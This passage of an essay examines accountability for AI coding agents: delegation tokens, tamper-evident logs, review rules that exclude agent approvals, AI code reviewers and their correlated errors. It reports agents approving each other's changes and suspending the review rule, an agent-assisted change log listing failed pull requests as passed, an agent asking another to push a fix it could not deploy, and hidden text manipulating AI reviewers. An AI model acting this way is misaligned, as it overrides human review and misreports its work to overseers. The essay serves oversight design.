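3. She signs a third token, the delegation token. It contains references to the other two, such as a hash of each (a short code calculated from the data, which changes if the data changes). It also states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
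4. Before allowing an action, the service that the agent wants to use checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry time.

The delegation token can protect the engineer as well as expose her. If the agent does something the token didn't cover, she can prove that she never authorised it, although she may still have to explain why nothing stopped it. The token could also help third parties. Under the law of agency, a principal can be responsible for an act that a third party reasonably believed the principal had authorised. South and colleagues point out that a third party who can check a token has less need to rely on appearances.

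Finally, somebody has to keep a log that the agent can't alter. On 1 October, a merge script at Bashi AI misread the test results and merged four pull requests that had not passed the required test. The company's change log, which agents helped to write, listed all four as having passed. Manji found the error because GitHub had kept its own record of the test results.

Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing or removing an entry later breaks the chain. This reveals tampering, but someone who controls the storage can still delete the whole log, as MJ Rathbun's operator could. Keeping a second copy with another organisation makes that harder.

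### The record of one merge

Suppose the online shop sets all this up. At six in the evening, the engineer authorises an agent to repair payment faults overnight, on condition that a colleague approves any new code. An alarm goes off at two in the morning, the agent writes a fix, and the colleague on call reads and accepts it. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source of the entry |
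|---|---|---|
| Person who delegated | The engineer's staff identity | Company login service |
| Agent | "payments-repair", with its model version | Agent's registration |
| Session | 4417, which an alarm started at 02:03 | Program that runs the agent |
| Parent session | None | Program that runs the agent |
| Task | Repair faults that set off the payment alarm | Delegation token |
| Limits | Payment code only; may merge approved changes; may not change settings | Delegation token |
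| Period | 18:00 to 06:00, unless the engineer cancels it | Delegation token |
| Change | Hash of the exact version merged | GitHub |
| Tests | Required test passed on that version at 02:19 | Testing service |
| Decision | Colleague accepted that version at 02:31 | Colleague's own login, confirmed on her phone |
| Merge | Agent's account, session 4417, at 02:32 | GitHub |
| Log position | Entry 90,212, with the hash of entry 90,211 | Separate log service |

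If customers pay twice again, the manager can ask the engineer why she let an agent work on payments overnight, and ask the colleague why she accepted this fix. These are separate decisions. Without the "Decision" row, the record would still look detailed and lead to the engineer, but it would contain no evidence that any person had accepted the four lines of code. The same evidence was missing from Manji's 71 disputed approvals, and an agent identity alone doesn't supply it.

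GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, already uses part of this scheme. Under what it calls composite identity, an agent's requests carry both the agent's service account and the identity of the person who asked for the work. GitLab allows a request only if both have permission. A junior developer therefore can't use the agent to reach code she couldn't open herself, and an agent working for an administrator doesn't get all of the administrator's powers. Amazon's engineers reportedly passed their own permissions to Kiro, so a separate limit on the agent's account might have prevented the deletion. But composite identity identifies the person who requested the work, who may never have looked at the result.

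There isn't yet an agreed way to do the rest. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to bind an agent's identity to a person's, make logs tamper-proof, and trace an action back to a person's authorisation. They list software development and deployment among the possible uses. Their project would first cover agents inside organisations, where the organisation controls the accounts. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would have been little help to matplotlib.

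The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk in November. The notice still describes the demonstration project as "planned". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale, and that still seems right.

### Making the review rule require a person

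Giving each agent its own account doesn't by itself stop one agent from approving another's work. On GitHub, Manji explains, the permission that allows an account to open pull requests also allows it to submit reviews. The rule that counts the approvals has to exclude agents, and he proposes several settings that would do this together:

- The file of code owners, which lists who answers for each part of the code, contains only people, and every merge needs a code owner's approval. Agents can still review and comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule.
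- Someone other than the account that pushed the latest version must approve it.
- Only people can change the protection settings. Agents at Bashi AI could suspend the rule that they were approving changes under.
- A person records the decision through a channel that no agent can use.

The last of these is the hardest to arrange, and the others depend on it. If an agent has the engineer's login, GitHub will count its approval as a code owner's. An agent that can operate her browser can do much the same while she is logged in. The shop could require a confirmation on her phone, or a physical key she has to touch, as long as the agent can't reach either. Putting the session's identifier in each review is a weaker measure. Manji also recommends this, but warns that an identifier which isn't bound to a separate identity is only the agent's own assertion.

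The extra work would be manageable at a company like Bashi AI. Sessions submitted 71 approvals there over two weeks, so a person would have to give about five more a day. Strict rules that an approval must cover the latest version are more of a nuisance. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals there because the pull request had changed since the review. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought in updates from the main branch. One engineer described approving the same work again after such an update as "close to zero effort". These repeat approvals show that a person was present, but they may also get reviewers into the habit of approving without looking.

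Manji therefore advises teams to write down what an approval means. One engineer said that at Bashi AI, an approval meant a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line. An auditor who knows this can decide whether it is enough. Manji also plans to tell his auditor which approvals were submitted by agents, since those approvals otherwise look like his own.

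He hadn't tried the four settings when he wrote, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. Apart from the separate channel, they use features that GitHub already offers. He mentions another project that moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026 after discovering the same problem.

### What a signature certifies

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, requires a person to sign for an agent's work. Every contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review the AI's code, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An "Assisted-by"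 line identifies the AI tool and model.

This rule keeps a person between the agent and the kernel's maintainers, and it takes almost no work to apply. But it depends on honesty, because the sign-off is ordinary text that an agent could type under anyone's name, and it doesn't show whether the person who signed read the change. Matplotlib's policy is stricter because a maintainer can test whether a contributor understands a change by asking about it.

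Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake than a line of text. The SLSA standard uses them for provenance, a statement signed by the build system that records which source code and build process produced a program. SLSA also sets requirements for the earlier stage, when a change enters the source code, including agreement between two trusted persons. Together, these would let an investigator trace a program on a live server back to the version of the code that people had accepted.

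Another framework, in-toto, covers the steps in between. A project's owner lists the steps, such as writing, testing and packaging, and the cryptographic keys that may sign for each. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing hashes of the step's input and output files. A customer's computer can then check that the right keys signed every step and that the files from one step are the same ones that entered the next. If an intruder swaps a file between testing and packaging, the hashes won't match.

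But the key may belong to a person or a machine. If the engineer lets an agent use her key, in-toto will accept the agent's signature as hers, just as GitHub accepted the sessions' approvals as Manji's. These systems are good at proving that nobody altered the files on the way, and they can prove which key signed. To tell who signed, a company also has to know who was able to use the key.

### Signing for work that nobody has seen

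The engineer signs the delegation token before the agent writes the fix. She can judge whether it's sensible to let this agent work on the payment code, but she knows nothing about the four lines it will write. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, her signature shows that she had authority over the decision, but not that she had the capacity to understand it.

Asking her more often might not help. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant frequent requests without properly reviewing them. Like IMDA, they would ask only about rare or sensitive actions.

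A company could use the delegation record to blame an employee unfairly. The signed token would name her as the person who delegated the work, even if her manager had told her to sign for every agent on the team. A field for the person who ordered the delegation would help, though managers may not want to add one.

### Agents that start other agents

The "Parent session" field was blank in the shop's record because an alarm had started the agent, but often one agent starts another. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several others, perhaps through different companies, and each makes calls under its own ID. If every ID links back to the agent that created it, the police can follow the links from one call to the original agent and its user. Without the links, the police might still find the user through internet addresses, but more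 slowly.

Permissions should stay the same or narrow along such a chain. If the engineer's agent may edit only the payment code, a second agent that it starts should not be able to edit anything else. OAuth handles a single step from a person to an agent well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several steps. The problem is worse when the agents belong to different organisations, each with its own rules.

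South and colleagues suggest that the second agent send back its interpretation of the limits before it starts. An accounting agent might reply that it will have read-only access to two columns of a transaction table. The user or the first agent then approves this interpretation, and the exchange is logged. If the first agent approves it, no person has checked whether the second agent understood the limits.

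A user can easily break the chain. Chan and colleagues concede that someone could copy the text of one session into a new one by hand, and the new session would have no recorded parent. A company could search its users' sessions for similar text, but only by reading their conversations. Chan and colleagues suggest that such intrusive measures might suit only high-stakes uses.

IDs can also mislead an investigator. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge a new one, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. Digital signatures and secure connections guard against much of this, but people can steal or lend keys. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. An innocent person whose ID is linked to an attack may lack the expertise to show that the system failed, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating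 an ID as conclusive evidence.

### What tracing would cost

An agent ID would have identified MJ Rathbun's operator only if someone had required the operator to register. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and wants platforms to be obliged to enforce them. The operator ran the agent on a machine they controlled, so the platforms it contacted would have had to ask for the ID.

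Chan and colleagues think services should still admit agents without IDs but could limit what those agents do. They also suggest making registration easy for people who run their own agents, much as Let's Encrypt automatically issues security certificates to websites. An automatic certificate would show that the same agent had returned, as MJ Rathbun's GitHub account already did, but tracing the agent to its operator would require checking a person's identity.

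An operator who wants to avoid registering can have the agent pose as a human contributor. MJ Rathbun announced that it was an agent, but one that hid this might pass as human. To prevent this, GitHub would have to verify the people behind all accounts, including programmers who have never used an agent. Many contributors to open-source software use pseudonyms. Some have an employer or a government that might punish them for what they work on, and an identity check could drive them away.

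The records also carry risks, because an identity provider that handles every login can see which services a person's agents use and when. Chan and colleagues worry that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent, and that advertisers could track long-running agents from site to site, as they now track people with cookies. They would therefore attach a user's identity to an ID only where the stakes are high, such as in critical infrastructure. That might cover changes to a payment system, but it wouldn't cover a spelling correction in a manual.

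People can be traced without publishing their names. The identity provider can give the same person a different pseudonym on each service, so that the services can't link their records of that person. With verifiable credentials, another standard that South and colleagues discuss, a person can prove one fact about herself and keep the rest private. A contributor could show matplotlib's maintainers that a verified adult is responsible for an agent, while the provider keeps the name and releases it only under a court order. People would still have to trust the provider, which could suffer a data breach or give in to an illegitimate demand.

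Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them, because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. He had invited the operator to contact him anonymously because he wanted to know how they had set the agent up, and he later asked them to shut it down. A provider that knew who the operator was could have passed on both requests the same day without telling Shambaugh.

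## Can an AI reviewer replace the second person?

Suppose the colleague on call at the online shop no longer wants to read payment fixes at half past two in the morning, so the shop lets an AI reviewer accept them instead. She might have noticed that a fix would charge customers twice, and she was a second person who would have to explain later that morning why it was accepted. An AI reviewer can catch such errors, perhaps better than someone who has just woken up, but it can't be accountable for accepting the fix. That responsibility passes to the people who let it approve changes, provided someone at the shop knows who they are.

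### What companies let AI reviewers decide

Copilot's reviews used to be only advisory. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. The option is off by default. A project's administrators can limit it to certain file paths, for example to let Copilot approve changes to the manual but not to the payment code, and organisation or enterprise administrators can forbid it. If someone adds commits after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses. Where a project requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's, the author may be the only person involved in a change.

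Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that the internet infrastructure company built for itself. Up to seven specialised agents examine a change for security, performance and other matters, and a coordinating agent combines their findings into a decision. A critical finding blocks the merge. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, the system withdraws any earlier approval. If an otherwise clean change has a single warning, the system still approves it with comments, because Cloudflare chose to lean towards approving.

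Cloudflare's AI review system checked 48,095 proposed changes in its first 30 days, at an average of $1.19 per review, and half of the reviews took under four minutes. Engineers can override the system in an emergency, and did so for 0.6% of the changes. Cloudflare wrote that, with the models available in April 2026, the system didn't replace human review. The AI reviewers often lacked information about why software was designed as it was, and couldn't confirm that every other program relying on a changed component had been updated to match.

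Anthropic's practice has moved further in the past year. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published when the company released its commercial review product, said that approving a change was "still a human call". In June, Fung (2026) wrote in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that her Claude Code team wanted human review where expertise mattered, such as for legal risk and security-sensitive code, and expected that boundary to move as models improved.

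The team's latest account came in October. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, report that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code and reviews every pull request. Several agents look for bugs, other agents vote on each finding, and an unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then reads the change and decides how many people must approve it. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the account, gives the levels:

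| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for staff only, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive parts such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

A second classifier can request a human reviewer even when the table doesn't require one. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. The commercial product still reports findings and leaves approval to people, and Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells customers to require a code owner's approval.

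From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the team also relies on automated tests, gradual releases and quick ways to undo a change. If many of the additional pull requests were small and safe, the share reverted would have fallen even if the AI reviewer had caught nothing more. That share also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. According to @IT, the team can't yet automatically tighten approval when reverts or incidents increase, and its engineers want to be able to do so before they let more changes merge without a person's approval.

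Other companies are trying similar arrangements. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the customer service company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled.

OpenAI's Auto-review approves an agent's actions instead of its finished code. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run commands. It used to need a person's permission for most things outside that area, such as contacting a website. Auto-review, which OpenAI describes in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", sends the request to a separate agent that considers what the user asked for and what damage the action could do.

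*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of an AI reviewer with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and asked the user a question after the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 requests and might not have considered each one carefully.

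The example doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Separate tests used invented cases where an agent went too far, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer denied 90.3% of these and allowed nearly one in ten. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to stop a model that hides its intentions.

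### How many faults do they catch?

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on real faults from open-source Python projects. They traced each fault to the pull request that introduced it, gave that pull request to an AI reviewer, and checked whether any of the reviewer's comments identified the fault. Across 174 cases, the two best reviewers found about a third of the faults and nearly half of the most serious ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judges a reviewer by how helpful its comments seem could badly overestimate how many faults it catches.

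Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what merges. Their results probably understate what current AI reviewers can do, because the strongest model they used, GPT-5.2, is well behind today's best and was tested in fairly simple set-ups.

The benchmark also has no human score for comparison. Every fault in it had already got past whatever review the project gave it, so an AI reviewer that finds a third of them is finding faults that people missed. But the benchmark can't show whether the AI reviewer would miss faults that people normally catch, because those faults never entered the code.

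A reviewer's designers also choose how sure it must be before it comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some additional faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. This is sensible when the reviewer only gives advice. If the same reviewer gains the power to approve changes, the absence of a comment can mean approval, even where there was some evidence of a fault but too little for a comment. A team that lets an advisory reviewer approve changes should probably have it comment on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

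AI reviewers can raise many false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often said correct code failed its requirements, and that asking them for explanations and proposed fixes could make this worse. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested 2,269 reviews where the code changed over several rounds, reports high rates of both false alarms and missed faults.

When the author is also an agent, it may act on every comment and trigger another review each time. One of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds in a night. About 59% of the places where the reviewer kept raising problems contained code that had been there since the first round. The reviewer was finding old faults a few at a time, so one pass shouldn't be assumed to find everything. The team changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the average number of reviews before a change passed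 fell from 2.08 to 1.32.

Pairing a person with an AI reviewer may help less than expected. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI assistance reported a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones. The assistance may have drawn their attention to the easier problems.

### When the author and the reviewer share a model

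A second reviewer is most useful when it misses different faults from the first. If two reviewers each miss half of all serious faults, and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the faults get past both. But if they always miss the same faults, half get past and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this effect in ten models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* equally correlated ones are worth, where *r* is the correlation:

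n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Ten votes were therefore worth about three and a half independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. So a better model may catch more faults on its own but add less as a second opinion.

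Shared errors can also make an AI reviewer appear to favour certain models. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers to choose from. Two models may make the same error less often when they write and review code.

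The evidence on code supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led to a change, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. In another test, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known faults in Codex's code than in people's. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. A shared blind spot could explain the differences, but so could Codex's faults being harder to find. The second test also included only faults that people had already confirmed.

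The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, searched five weeks of logs for changes reviewed first by Claude and then by another company's model. Of the 51 second reviews, 29 found at least one serious bug, such as a refund counted twice. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. Twelve of the 29 reviews were of a single large pull request, and some bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. The logs also contain no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

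That comparison matters because one model doesn't produce the same review every time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found an overlap of 52.2% between reviews by the same model, measured as the findings two reviews share divided by all the findings in either. A second review by the same model can therefore produce new findings, even if a different model would produce more.

Anthropic relies partly on giving its reviewers different jobs. Clinton says narrowly focused agents "do not share biases and blindspots". That seems too strong for agents running on the same model. Separate instructions can make one agent look at passwords and another at payments, but both may misunderstand the same function.

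Running the code can settle a question that more opinions can't. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents, some assigned to look for objections, that unanimously confirmed a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The shop's AI reviewer would be more convincing if it charged a test customer and counted the payments than if nine more agents agreed with it.

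### Should people stop reviewing code?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review most changes. He believes agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team at least as well as people, and at lower cost. He thinks human review of agents' code offers little assurance, because the code looks plausible, the tests pass and close reading takes too long. He also argues that human review costs as much as ever, while the number of faults that only a person would catch keeps shrinking.

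Monperrus's argument about assurance is the strongest of these, and it is consistent with Romanchuk and Bondar's account of reviewers who approve more than they can understand. His case that agents already match people at finding defects is weaker because it relies on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults that somebody has already reported. The best agents repair over 80% of those faults, but in a test that Pereira and colleagues built from the same collection, the best reviewers noticed only about a third when nobody had pointed them out. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with the 52.2% overlap between reviews by one model.

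Monperrus recognises that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. He proposes that several agents, possibly on different models, agree before a change is merged, and that specialised models review security. This should be better than a single reviewer, but the correlations that Hossain and colleagues found make agreement less reassuring than the number of votes suggests. He also accepts that text hidden in code can manipulate the agent reviewing it, a problem that human reviewers don't have and nobody has fully solved.

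He also considers the objection that an automated approval leaves nobody accountable when a change does harm. He replies that ethical questions belong in planning software and monitoring it after release, and that companies can govern agent review like any other automated check. This is reasonable for a question such as whether to collect customers' locations, but it doesn't help a manager who wants to know why four particular lines of code went into the payment system.

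Monperrus still keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. He and the defenders of human review therefore disagree largely about how many changes need human approval. He would also bring in a person when an agent flags uncertainty, but an agent won't flag a mistake it is confident about.

In 2025, GitHub took the opposite view, that nothing should ship until a person is willing to take responsibility for it. It argued that someone has to choose between competing designs, teach junior colleagues and ask whether a feature should exist at all. Kamalı and colleagues imagine reviewers supervising agents, with people making the key decisions so that the team keeps its judgement, accountability and understanding of the code. Both views depend on people having the time to examine a change and the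 freedom to reject it.

Osmani and colleagues prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, should catch it, rather than whether a person read the code. This is a good way to look for faults. For accountability, their team follows the norm "You land it, you own it", under which whoever merges a small or medium change normally fixes it if it breaks. This keeps one person answerable for the change, but the team loses a second person who had no stake in it, could have rejected it, and would also have had to explain approving it.

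### Who answers when the AI approves?

If the shop's AI reviewer approves a faulty payment fix, the manager has little to gain from asking it to justify itself, but she can ask who allowed it to approve changes to payment code, who wrote its instructions, who chose the model, and who decided that such a fix was low-risk. At a small company, one engineer may have done all of this and also given the coding agent its task. The change is then self-approved, even though two agents took part, because the engineer controlled both. If a colleague controlled the reviewer's settings instead, that would restore some of the separation of duties, since the engineer couldn't relax the check on her own agent's work.

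Cloudflare divides up some of these choices. Reimann explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that each area of the company's engineering standards, such as security, has an owner who gives final approval to each standard. At first the AI reviewer only comments when a change breaks a new standard. It withholds approval only after the company has separately decided to enforce that standard. The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them. If a standard proves harmful, engineers know who owns it. But the owner of the security standards can't answer for the reviewer's general lean towards approval, which is a separate choice and needs an owner too.

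At Anthropic, code owners may decide which low-risk changes can merge on automated checks alone. Clinton says that the company logs every automated approval with the reasoning behind it, and that people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments for a person to approve, while the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. The Claude Code team also runs its reviewer every day on pull requests that caused past incidents, and scores it again whenever someone changes its instructions, tools or model.

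The shop would need a similar test if it rented its reviewer, because the provider might replace the model without the shop choosing to. An upgrade can change a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. After an upgrade at Anthropic, an agent that investigated alerts and had no power to deploy code messaged another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that limits should apply to what agents can access and do, since instructions and assumptions about a model's abilities weren't enough.

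The person who sets the threshold should also be able to say how many faults she expects to get through. Suppose the shop's agents make 1,000 low-risk changes a month and 2% of them, or 20, contain a serious fault. A reviewer that catches a third of those faults lets about 13 through, and one that catches 90% lets two through. Her manager can then ask why she thought the expected number was tolerable, what she did to check it, and why payment fixes were on the list.
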